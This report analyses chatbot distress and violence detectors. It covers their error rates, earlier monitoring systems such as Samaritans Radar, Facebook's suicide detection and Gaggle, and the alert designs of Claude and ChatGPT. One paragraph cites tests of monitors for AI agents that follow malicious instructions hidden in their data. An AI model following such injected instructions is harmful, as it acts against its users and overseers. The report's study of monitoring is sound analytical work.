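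Finally, a company can train a new probe on the same activations, using invented examples and a few dozen labeled conversations. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* warns that using its method to detect users' vulnerabilities could make manipulation or surveillance easier. A company that deletes the activations but keeps the conversations can still recreate the activations by running the conversations through the model again. A new probe could therefore score conversations that users had before anyone planned to build it.

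OpenAI has already expanded its scanning to include people who might need help. Its investigators once looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. A company can likewise switch from looking for people to help to looking for people to report.

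### How many people talk about suicide with ChatGPT

The number of people a new use would affect depends on how many show the signs being sought. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. Newspapers used this calculation for headlines such as Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

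OpenAI calls the estimates an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially. If the system that did the counting wrongly included 0.05% of users, a third of the 0.15% would be mistakes. OpenAI did not publish that system's error rate. In its May 2026 post on safety summaries, OpenAI calls such cases uncommon but gives no new percentage, so this section uses the October 2025 figures.

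### A worked example: suicidal planning

The following detectors are hypothetical. Suppose one catches 90% of the people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a week, it would flag

- 90% of 1.2 million people, or 1.08 million correctly;
- 1% of the other 798.8 million, or about 8 million wrongly.

With b for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false positive rate, the positive predictive value is

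PPV = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)) = 0.00135 / (0.00135 + 0.009985) ≈ 12%.

About seven in every eight flags would be false. That percentage would be the same if ChatGPT had twice as many users, because the formula does not include the number of users. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives for its system to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

The assumed 90% sensitivity is also generous. The best high-stakes probe achieved 43% with a 1% false positive rate. At that sensitivity, the detector would find only 516,000 people, and its positive predictive value would fall to about 6%. That probe had a different, vaguer target, so these figures are only a rough guide to how a distress probe would perform.

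The 1% also has to apply to a person's whole week. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how quickly errors accumulate when a system has several chances to raise an alarm. If each try has a false positive rate of p and the errors are unrelated, the probability of at least one false alarm in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 5% rate becomes 40% over ten tries. On the same assumption, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of messages would flag 39% of harmless users who send 50 messages a week. In practice, errors cluster among certain users. A novelist may set off the detector every day while most people never do, so the true share would probably be between 1% and 39%.

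It takes many examples to confirm that a threshold gives a low false positive rate. By Gao's formula, a company needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to have 95% confidence that a threshold keeps false alarms to 5%. For 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. Those cases also have to resemble the traffic the detector will scan. When Gao tested monitors for AI agents that follow malicious instructions hidden in their data, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20%. Another monitor in the same tests had an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 real cases, which is a small sample.

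### Violence is much rarer

Nobody has published a comparable estimate of how many ChatGPT users are planning to attack someone. Suppose it is one in a million in a given week, or 800 people, and the detector has a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate for the suicidal planning detector. The table compares the results, assuming 90% sensitivity at every stage.

| | Suicidal planning | Violence, one detector | Violence, with an independent second check |
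|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed base rate | 0.15% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| True flags | 1.08 million | 720 | about 650 |
| False flags | about 8 million | about 800,000 | about 8,000 |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 0.09% | 7.5% |

A single detector for violence would wrongly flag about 1,100 people for every one it correctly found. If the company lowered the detector's threshold to catch more attackers, and accepted a false positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag another 7.2 million people. It could find at most 80 more attackers, since it already finds 720 of the 800, so there would be at least 90,000 more false flags for each additional attacker found.

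A second check that also catches 90% of real cases and removes 99% of the false flags would lose only 72 of the true ones. It would also make human review feasible. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing 800,000 flags a week would take more than 3,300 full-time people, while reviewing only those that pass the second check would take about 36.

The same check would raise the positive predictive value for suicidal planning from 12% to 92%. For violence, the value would reach only 7.5%, because violence has a much lower base rate.

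### Why the second check is not independent

These results depend on the second check making its mistakes independently of the first, so that it is no more likely to misjudge harmless people the first detector flagged than other harmless people. But the first detector has already picked out the confusing cases. Someone writing a thriller or quoting an abusive ex-partner is more likely than most users to fool both.

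Using a probe for the first stage and a text classifier for the second does not guarantee independence either. Gao points out that activations are a fixed function of what the model has read. They therefore add no information about the user beyond what is in the full text, although a small classifier may find them easier to use. If the transcript does not show whether a threat is a joke, both stages lack that information.

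Probes and language models make partly different mistakes, as Anthropic found with jailbreaks. In *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, combining a probe with a language model often worked better than using either alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two. A second check is therefore worth having, but its benefit is uncertain. If it wrongly confirmed 10% of the first detector's false flags instead of 1%, about 80,000 false flags would remain, and the positive predictive value would fall from 7.5% to 0.8%.

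A more independent check would need evidence from outside the transcript. A chatbot can ask what someone means or whether they are safe, and the answer is new information. A human reviewer brings better judgement than a classifier but usually reads the same transcript. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

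OpenAI refers far fewer people to the police than these hypothetical detectors would flag. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. That is roughly 15 a week, compared with about 8,650 weekly flags in the example with two independent checks. If OpenAI's detectors worked as in the example, its staff would be dismissing more than 99% of the flags they received. The real proportion is unknown. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not give the number of users or conversations behind the referrals, or the number of arrests or charges that followed, so outsiders cannot work out how often a referral was a mistake.

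### A banner and a police visit

A simple inequality shows when a flag is reliable enough to act on. Let B be the good that an action does for a correctly flagged case, and C the harm it does when the flag is false. Acting on every flag does more good than harm on average if

PPV × B > (1 − PPV) × C.

If 12% of flags are correct, there are about seven false flags for each true one. Showing a helpline banner is then worthwhile if a needless one does less than about one-seventh as much harm as a needed one does good. That seems likely, since most people can ignore a banner in a second. Eight million unneeded banners a week would still annoy some users and might make others less willing to talk openly, so the false positive rate matters even for a banner.

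A police visit can frighten or endanger an innocent person, particularly one who is already in a mental health crisis. Preventing a killing is also worth far more than showing someone a phone number, so B is larger too. With two fully independent checks, the police would visit about 12 harmless people for each dangerous one, which some people might defend. The figure rises to about 120 if the second check wrongly confirms 10% of the false flags, and to about 1,100 with a single detector. Those two ratios would be very hard to defend, especially since some of the correctly flagged people would never have carried out their plans. A detector can therefore be accurate enough to trigger a banner but not a police visit.

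Doctors face the same arithmetic, even with much better data than a chat transcript. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 models from studies covering more than 14 million people. Most had good overall accuracy, at 0.80 or higher. Yet for most models, no more than 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so. *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2017) pooled results for the risk scales that clinicians use, often with patients who have already harmed themselves. About 5.5% of those rated high-risk later died by suicide.

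The 12% in the worked example looks better only because a flag counts as correct when the user has written about suicidal planning, whether or not an attempt follows.

In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence tells staff not to use risk scales to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment, and to focus on what the person needs. A chatbot company could do something similar by offering help to anyone who seems distressed.

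## Earlier distress detectors on social media and in schools

Text-based distress detectors on social media and in schools have a longer record than any chatbot detector. Offering help to anyone who seems distressed can do harm if the wrong person hears about the distress. Samaritans, a British charity that runs a suicide helpline, released a distress detector for Twitter in 2014 and suspended it nine days later. Facebook began scanning posts for suicidal thoughts in 2017, and its parent company now alerts emergency services about thousands of people a year. Many American schools scan what students type in the name of suicide prevention, and some pass what they find to the police.

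### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans launched Radar, a free web application, on 29 October 2014 to give people a second chance to notice a friend's worrying tweet. Radar searched the public tweets of every account a subscriber followed. BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* lists some of the phrases Radar looked for, including "tired of being alone", "hate myself" and "help me". If a tweet contained one, Radar emailed the subscriber a link to it, with advice on how to offer support.

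The person who wrote the tweet had not agreed to this and was not told about the alert. According to Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014), about 3,000 people had activated Radar by 2 November, and it was reportedly tracking more than 1.64 million accounts. That is nearly 550 accounts per user.

Samaritans saw little risk to privacy, because the tweets were public and subscribers could already read them. Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter*, a case study of the project, explains why many people disagreed. If someone with few followers tweets while most of them are asleep, hardly anyone will see the tweet, and the writer may be relying on that. An email alert makes it much more likely that someone will see it. The petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, by the technology writer Adrian Short, argued that Radar also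 created new information by adding a judgement about the writer's mental health to a public tweet.

Many of the critics had mental health problems themselves or belonged to online communities of people who did. A former Samaritans volunteer asked what would happen if one of your followers was your stalker. Anyone could sign up for Radar, so it could alert a stalker or bully when their target was most vulnerable. Other people said they would stop tweeting about how they felt. One person who signed the petition wrote, "I no longer feel safe talking about my feelings", according to Irish Tech News. The petition said Radar had even made some people less willing to phone the Samaritans helpline in a crisis.

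Samaritans at first let only organizations opt out, by sending the charity a message, but extended the option to individuals after the complaints began. The option did not help people who had never heard of Radar, and those who opted out had to let Samaritans keep a record of their decision. According to the petition asking Twitter to shut Radar down, it could be acceptable only if people explicitly opted in to being monitored.

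Radar also raised many false alarms. Song lyrics and film quotes could trigger it, and press reports suggested that only 4% of its alerts were genuine. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, mentioned this figure in a letter to Samaritans without saying how it was calculated. The regulator doubted that a system with such a low success rate could be treating people fairly.

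Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015), a post on a data protection blog, reproduces in full the regulator's letter of 19 December 2014. Samaritans had maintained that it was not responsible for the data passing through Radar. The regulator disagreed, because the charity had decided what the application was for and how it worked. The regulator also rejected the argument that public tweets were free to use, reasoning that people take an email from Samaritans seriously and would read a tweet differently once the charity had linked it to a warning. It concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant with the Data Protection Act".

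The letter also shows how a system meant to help people can collect records useful for other purposes. Samaritans stored every tweet that Radar tagged and a count of the flags against each account. Those counts could be used to rank people by how often they sounded desperate, which could interest an employer or the police as well as a friend. Samaritans later deleted all the data.

Radar was already offline when the regulator wrote. Samaritans suspended it on 7 November 2014, apologized a week later and closed it permanently in March 2015. The regulator understood that nobody had complained of actual damage or distress while it was running. The case against Radar therefore rests on people's fears and what they said they would do. Nobody measured whether they tweeted less or avoided the helpline. But these were the people Radar was designed to help, and Samaritans had tested it mostly on people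 connected with the project.

### Facebook's suicide detection

Facebook's system sends its flags to the company's staff instead of to followers. *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) announced that Facebook was using pattern recognition to find posts and live videos in which someone might be expressing suicidal thoughts. The company had expanded its efforts after several people broadcast their suicides live early that year.

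A text classifier scores posts and comments. Those with high scores go to trained reviewers, who also handle posts that other users report. A reviewer can show the author helpline numbers and suggest contacting a friend. If the danger seems imminent, the reviewer can call the local emergency services and ask for a welfare check, a visit to find out whether someone is safe. These visits are meant to help, but in many places police officers carry them out.

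Users never opted in to Facebook's scanning for suicide risk. The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018) reported that they could avoid it only by not posting or by deleting their accounts.

The company has published several figures for its contacts with emergency services.

| Announced | Number | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|
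| November 2017 | Over 100 | Welfare checks in one month that began with automated detection |
| September 2018 | Over 1,000 | Welfare checks since the program began that started with automated detection |
| November 2018 | About 3,500 | People whom first responders reached in the past year with Facebook's help |
| July 2026 | Over 19,000 | Referrals to emergency services in 2025, across Facebook and Instagram |

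The figures are hard to compare because the later ones may include cases that users reported. The latest is about 52 referrals a day. The figures don't include how many of the people were in danger or what happened to them after the visit. Facebook told the Times that it did not track the outcomes of its calls to the police, for privacy reasons. It also declined to share its system's accuracy, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). Following up on individuals would mean collecting more sensitive data about them, but without outcomes, no one, including Facebook, can estimate how often a call saves a life or frightens someone who was safe.

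The Times obtained four police reports about Facebook's calls. In Rock Hill, South Carolina, the company gave police the coordinates of a man who was broadcasting a suicide attempt. Two other people had already called about him but didn't know where he was. Officers found him and took him to a hospital. In Mashpee, Massachusetts, Facebook called almost an hour after police had learned of another man's broadcast, and he was already dead. In Macon, Georgia, officers found a teenager before the company called, and she survived.

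The fourth report was about a woman in Ohio who had posted that she was walking home and intended to kill herself. When an officer found her, she denied having suicidal thoughts. He told her she had to go to a hospital, either voluntarily or in custody, and drove her there for an evaluation. The officer put his own concern ahead of what she told him about herself, though the post was alarming and her denial does not prove that she was safe.

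Facebook's call clearly made a difference in only one of these cases, although four reports are far too few to estimate a success rate. The Times did not say which cases began with the classifier and which with a report from a user. Users make mistakes too. The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017) describes how police spent two hours in Alicia Raimundo's New York hotel room and took away her sharp objects because an acquaintance had reported song lyrics in her Facebook status as suicidal. An automated system can make the same mistake with many more people.

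Mason Marks, a health law scholar, argued in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* that this kind of prediction could lead to needless confinement, violent encounters with the police, and even a higher risk of suicide. Marks considered Facebook's program a form of medical practice and wanted regulators to require evidence that it was safe and effective. Facebook denied that it was health screening. Either way, the company made decisions that could put someone in a psychiatric ward, with much less evidence than a new drug would need.

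### Why Europe got a different version

Facebook left the European Union out of the program because EU law gives extra protection to health data. In early 2019, it told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main EU regulator, that it wanted to extend the system to Europe and send details of users at risk to the police and voluntary organizations. According to its *Annual Report 2020* (2021), the commission questioned whether the plan had a legal basis and adequate safeguards, and suggested that Facebook consult public health authorities first.

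In late 2020, Facebook proposed using the detector in Europe only to remove posts that broke its rules. The Commission had no significant concerns about this version, provided it was used only for content moderation. Mosseri (2020) explained in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* that the technology could hide a post from recommendations, or delete it if the system was very confident that it broke the rules, but could not pass it to a reviewer who might offer help to the person who posted it.

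A human reviewer would presumably make fewer mistakes than software, but Instagram's European policy director, Tara Hopkins, explained in the Irish Examiner's *Instagram brings enhanced self-harm content detection tools to the UK* that regulators might count a reviewer's decision to send someone support as a mental health assessment. Deleting a post does not require anyone to decide whether its author is ill.

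As a result, a suicidal European could have their post hidden without anyone contacting them. This protected users from mistaken police visits, but a system that waits for users to report posts would probably miss many people. In the United States, automated detection found more than 80% of the accounts that the company referred to local organizations and emergency services between August and October 2020. The company introduced the full system in Britain, which had by then left the EU, in April 2022 after talks with the health department and the data-protection regulator. The EU was still excluded.

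### What Meta does now

Meta, Facebook's parent company, still uses pattern recognition followed by human review. On its *Suicide prevention* page, Meta credits the resulting welfare checks with saving lives but gives no figures for outcomes.

Meta is also extending the approach to its chatbot, Meta AI. Its July 2026 announcement, *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*, introduced alerts for parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account. A dedicated AI system looks for chats that suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm, and a person checks each flagged chat before Meta sends an alert. If the teenager's intent is unclear, Meta alerts the parent anyway and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary. Meta already told supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searched Instagram for suicide or self-harm terms, and it extended those alerts to Facebook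 in October, as Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*.

Meta said in July that it was also building a system to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that an adult or teenager is at imminent risk of suicide. The company presents this as an extension of its work on posts, but the system would examine private conversations with a chatbot rather than posts meant for others to read.

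### What a welfare check can lead to

Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of the welfare checks that technology companies request, but deaths are easier to count. The Washington Post, in *When a call to the police for help turns deadly* (2022), identified 178 people whom American police shot and killed between 2019 and 2021 after someone had called for help on their behalf. There is no national total of such calls, so the risk per visit can't be calculated from that count. Any one check is very unlikely to end in a death, but a company that requests thousands of them should take the possibility seriously.

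A more common result is a trip to a hospital, sometimes against the person's will. The best evidence on whether this helps comes from *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), a study of involuntary hospitalization in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by the economists Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy. The study relies on the fact that some doctors hospitalize more of their patients than others do, and that chance largely determines which doctor evaluates a patient. Directly comparing hospitalized patients with those who were released would be misleading, because the hospitalized patients were probably more ill to begin with.

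This comparison measures the effect of hospitalization on people whom some doctors would admit and others would send home. Hospitalization nearly doubled their probability of dying by suicide or drug overdose within three months, and nearly doubled their probability of being charged with a violent crime. The researchers found signs that hospital stays disrupted people's work and housing, which may be part of the reason. The result does not apply to people in such obvious danger that every doctor would admit them, but many of the people a text detector flags are likely to be borderline cases.

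Hospitalization seems to help some people. *Estimated Average Treatment Effect of Psychiatric Hospitalization in Patients With Suicidal Behaviors* (Ross et al., 2024) analyzed the records of almost 200,000 American veterans who came to emergency or urgent care with suicidal thoughts or after an attempt. After adjusting for differences between patients, it estimated that about 12% would attempt suicide within a year whether or not they were hospitalized. But hospitalization reduced the risk for about 28% of patients, particularly those who had made an attempt within the past day, and raised it for about 24%. The study was not a randomized trial, so unrecorded differences between patients could have affected the result.

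Coercion can also make people less willing to ask for help again. In *Investigating the impact of involuntary psychiatric hospitalization on youth and young adult trust and help-seeking in pathways to care*, Jones and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 people aged 16 to 27 who had been involuntarily hospitalized. Most described some loss of trust, and some had become unwilling to tell professionals about suicidal feelings. Forty interviews cannot show how common this reaction is, but it is a particular problem for a detector that depends on people saying how they feel.

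The US Department of Veterans Affairs takes a gentler approach. It uses AI to search medical records for veterans at high risk, then offers them appointments and other services. The Times reported preliminary findings of fewer deaths among veterans in the program than among others, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. An unneeded offer is a nuisance, but the veteran can decline it.

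### Monitoring software in American schools

Companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian sell schools software that scans what students write, search for or store on school accounts and devices. They market it as a way to prevent suicide and violence. When Gaggle's software flags something, the company's staff can review it and alert the school. If they consider the danger imminent and nobody at the school answers, Gaggle may ask the police for a welfare check.

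A school may tell students about the monitoring, and their parents may have signed a form, but a student who needs a school account for homework can't easily refuse it. The software often keeps running at night and at weekends.

Some alerts identify students in serious danger. Ellen Barry of The New York Times described a case from Neosho, Missouri, in *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens* (2024). A 16-year-old texted a friend from her school laptop that she was planning to kill herself. Monitoring software alerted the school's head counselor, who contacted the police, and an officer woke her mother in the middle of the night. The girl had already harmed herself and was rushed to a hospital. Without the alert, her family might not have found out until morning. In Connecticut, however, police woke another family over a poem their daughter had written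 years earlier, and the family remembered the visit as a terrible experience.

School districts rarely publish figures showing which kind of case is more common. Sharon Lurye of the Associated Press obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, for *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested — for AI surveillance false alarms* (2025). Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents there in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 false alarms from homework. In one case, the software flagged a student for writing "mental health" in a college essay.

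By that count, more than a third of the alerts deserved attention, far higher than the 4% that the press reported for Radar. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Gaggle looks for drugs, nudity and threats as well as signs of suicide, and an alert could deserve attention without involving a student in danger. The records also cannot show how many students in distress the software missed.

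In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations under the state's Baker Act, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of the hospitalized students may have needed urgent care, but the number of hospitalizations doesn't show how many benefited.

Schools often use the alerts for discipline too, though the software is sold for suicide prevention. For *Hidden Harms* (2022), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, surveyed teachers at schools with monitoring software. Of these teachers, 78% knew of students whom the software had flagged for discipline, and 44% knew of students whom the police had contacted because of it. These are shares of teachers, so they don't measure what proportion of students got into trouble.

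The consequences of an alert can be severe. Lurye describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans while chatting with friends who had teased her about her complexion. Gaggle's software flagged the joke, and she was arrested that morning. According to a lawsuit by her family, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had not used the software as intended and should have used the joke to teach her something. But the school and the police decided how to respond to the alert, so the software's intended use did not protect her.

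Monitoring can also expose secrets that have nothing to do with danger. When the Seattle Times and the Associated Press requested records about Gaggle from the school district in Vancouver, Washington, the district accidentally gave the reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. Bryan and Lurye reported in *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* (2025) that at least six students may have been outed to school officials after writing about their sexuality or gender. In *Hidden Harms*, 29% of LGBTQ students said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. That share overstates how many students were outed, because several people can know the same student.

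In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 58% of students at monitored schools said they did not share their true thoughts or ideas online because of the monitoring, and 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for. Some of that caution may be what schools want. The answers were self-reported, and the survey had no question about whether students in distress in particular kept quiet. Still, if a student avoids searching for help with self-harm, the software has no search to flag to a counselor.

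In 2025, current and former students in Lawrence sued their school district, arguing that Gaggle's scanning amounted to unconstitutional surveillance. District leaders, however, believed that the software had helped them protect students. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, heard similar accounts from school staff for *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2023), but found little evidence on how accurate such software is or whether it reduces suicide. The rescue in Neosho is good evidence that an alert can save a life, but it can't show whether scanning every student does more good than harm.

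### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

Distress detectors for chatbots are likely to raise the same false alarms. Song lyrics, an old poem and a college essay can all sound like a crisis out of context, and people ask chatbots for help with this kind of writing. Better language models should make fewer of these mistakes than a list of phrases did. But the Facebook case in New York, which an acquaintance reported, shows that people make them too, so human review will not remove them all.

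Privacy is a bigger issue for chatbots than it was for Radar. People who post on Twitter or Facebook know that others might read their posts, and some hope that a friend will respond. Someone who confides in a chatbot may have chosen it because no other person would find out. If people felt betrayed when a charity drew attention to their public tweets, they may react more strongly when a company passes on a private conversation. But a user might also tell a chatbot about a plan they have hidden from everyone else, which strengthens the case for acting on it.

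School monitoring differs from chatbot monitoring because students cannot easily avoid it and the school has power over them. An adult who dislikes how a chatbot company handles flags can switch to another chatbot, at least if the company explains its policy clearly. This makes chatbot monitoring less coercive, but people in distress can also easily avoid detection by leaving or by no longer mentioning how they feel. Chatbot monitoring is more like school monitoring when a school or an employer supplies the chatbot, or when a parent supervises a teenager's account.

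Unlike these older systems, a chatbot can also ask the person what they meant. Radar emailed a follower without checking with the person who had tweeted, and Gaggle's software does not talk to the student whose essay it flags. A chatbot can ask whether a despairing line is a song lyric before a company decides whether anyone else needs to know.

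## Claude's crisis banner and ChatGPT's alerts to contacts and parents

Anthropic and OpenAI both scan conversations for signs that a user may be suicidal, but they differ in whom they tell. On Claude.ai, the user sees a banner of helplines when a conversation is flagged. ChatGPT also suggests helplines, and OpenAI may alert an adult the user has chosen or, if the user is a teenager with a linked account, a parent. All of these measures are meant to help the user. Both companies have said much more about what the user will see than about what happens to the flag afterwards.

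### The banner on Claude.ai

Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm describes automated systems that look for users who may be expressing suicidal thoughts. The systems also flag fiction centered on suicide and people asking how to help someone else. When a conversation is flagged, Claude.ai shows a banner with services the user can call, text or chat with. ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the services, and the user's location determines which ones appear.

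According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a separate detection system triggers the banner, so the banner doesn't depend on what Claude writes. A user who dismisses it won't see it again for about two hours. Users may also see a link to a safety plan, a short personal guide listing warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. The nonprofit Koko provides the safety plan tool, which takes about five minutes and requires no account.

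The protocol covers detection only in Anthropic's own consumer app. Someone who talks to Claude through another company's product may never see the banner.

Anthropic would rather show the crisis banner to people who don't need it than miss someone who does. Showing an unneeded banner does little harm, but a list of flagged accounts would be a very poor record of who is suicidal, because it would include novelists and worried relatives as well as people in danger.

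### What Anthropic leaves unsaid

Anthropic tells users that there are "no consequences for your account based on your decision to access resources". This promise covers the user's choice to contact a helpline or ignore the banner, but not the flag that triggered the banner. Anthropic also promises not to send conversations to helplines or to Koko, but this doesn't limit what its own staff can see.

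Anthropic does not state in either document whether it stores the flag, who can see it, or whether it can affect other decisions about the account. The system may show the banner and then discard the score. Some record has to last two hours to keep the banner from reappearing, but it could be on the user's device. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how long it keeps these flags and whether account reviewers see them.

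Another classifier on Claude.ai does affect accounts. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, and if someone mentions being younger, the classifier flags the conversation for review. Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. A 16-year-old who mentions their age while writing about self-harm could therefore get a helpline banner and also lose the account, perhaps just when they are relying on it.

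The protocol also mentions internal procedures for concerns that reach Anthropic in other ways, such as user reports or third-party referrals. Staff then assess how specific and imminent the suicide risk is. Anthropic does not list the possible responses, so it is unclear whether they include calling emergency services.

### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's alerts involve more people. The company's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process for adults, which begins when a user enters another adult's details in the settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline or don't answer, the feature stays inactive and the user can choose someone else.

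If automated monitoring later finds signs of a serious risk, ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with them directly and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the situation, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short notice by email, text message or in the app. The notice gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in, but includes no details or transcripts from the chat.

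OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* also commits the company not to send a conversation for human review or notify the contact unless the user has seen the warning. Users therefore learn that staff may read their conversation before any staff member does so. Neither Samaritans Radar nor Facebook's system offered this advance notice.

The warning also has a drawback, because it appears before anyone has checked whether the flag is right. For example, a novelist whose suicide scene sets off the detector will learn that her sister may get a message about her, and then have to wait for a reviewer to dismiss the case. OpenAI does not say whether she could stop the message by removing her sister as a contact during the review.

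It is also slightly unclear what the feature covers. In its May announcement, OpenAI described the trigger as discussion of self-harm, but its current help page refers to suicide. Someone who self-harms without wanting to die can't tell from this whether the feature still applies to them.

Reviewers can meet a one-hour target only if few conversations reach them. The hypothetical detector for suicidal planning described earlier would flag about 9 million ChatGPT users a week. If 1% of those users had a trusted contact, reviewers would receive about 91,000 cases a week, of which 80,000 would be false alarms. At ten minutes per case, the reviews would take about 380 full-time staff. OpenAI describes its team as small, so it probably uses a much higher threshold than in this example or has far fewer users enrolled. With a higher threshold, fewer people would receive a needless warning, but the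 detector would miss more people in danger.

### Parental alerts

OpenAI introduced alerts to parents in September 2025. A parent or teenager can invite the other to link accounts. Once the accounts are linked, the alerts are on by default, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. Trained reviewers check what the detector flags. Parents cannot read the conversations and receive only the information needed to support the teenager's safety.

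A teenager's consent means less than an adult's because it covers the whole package of parental controls, including content settings and hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. A teenager can't turn off the alerts while keeping the accounts linked, or ask OpenAI to alert an aunt instead of a linked parent. They can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI then tells the parent. The steps OpenAI lists for a parental alert do not include warning the teenager before staff review the conversation.

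There are good reasons for some of this, since parents are responsible for their children's safety and a 13-year-old may not foresee needing help. But if a parent makes the link a condition of having a phone, the teenager's acceptance is hardly voluntary.

Parents can also receive an alert when OpenAI bans a linked account over conversations related to acts of violence. OpenAI thus uses the same notification system both to help users and to report the results of moderation.

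| | Claude.ai banner | Trusted Contact | Parental alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | No opt-in | The user opts in and the contact accepts | The teenager agrees to link accounts, and alerts are on by default |
| Human review | None described | Yes, after a warning to the user | Yes, with no prior warning described |
| Who receives the message | The user | One adult the user chose | The linked parent or guardian |
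| What the message contains | Helplines | Notice that suicide came up in a concerning way | Notice of a serious self-harm concern, or of a ban over violence |
| How to avoid it | Dismiss the banner | Remove the contact, who receives a notice | Unlink the accounts, and the parent receives a notice |

### Tests of the parental alerts

OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it might sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, but thought this better than staying silent. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, and gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates.

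The institute's Geoffrey Fowler (2026) describes the tests in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. One tester posed as a 13-year-old and spent 15 minutes talking about harming herself. Other conversations lasted up to an hour. Across all the tests, the institute received four alerts, each for an account with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

OpenAI replied that the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work. The safety alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and an OpenAI spokesperson suggested that most of the tests might have finished before then, according to 凤凰网's summary of Reuters' reporting, *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked long enough, and that none of the test accounts received a timely alert.

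If OpenAI is right, the main gap affects families who link accounts during a crisis. The institute suspects a more serious problem, that the alerts depend on an account's history rather than on the severity of what a teenager writes. Such a system could miss the first time a teenager tells anyone about their distress. But four alerts are too few to establish how the alerts work. Outsiders also can't tell whether the detector missed the test conversations or human reviewers dismissed them.

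The testers also measured whether ChatGPT's replies directed teenagers to help. When clinical reviewers thought a prompt warranted a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of replies before OpenAI launched its teen mode in August 2026, and in 23% afterwards. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. After the launch, ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult, which is good advice unless that adult is contributing to the teenager's distress.

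### Safety summaries

A banner disappears once the user dismisses it, but the safety summaries described earlier record signs of distress for ChatGPT to use in later conversations. OpenAI uses a model trained for safety reasoning to write them, on the theory that a request that looks ordinary can mean something different if the user expressed suicidal thoughts the day before. Mental health experts advised the company on when to create the summaries and how long ChatGPT should take them into account.

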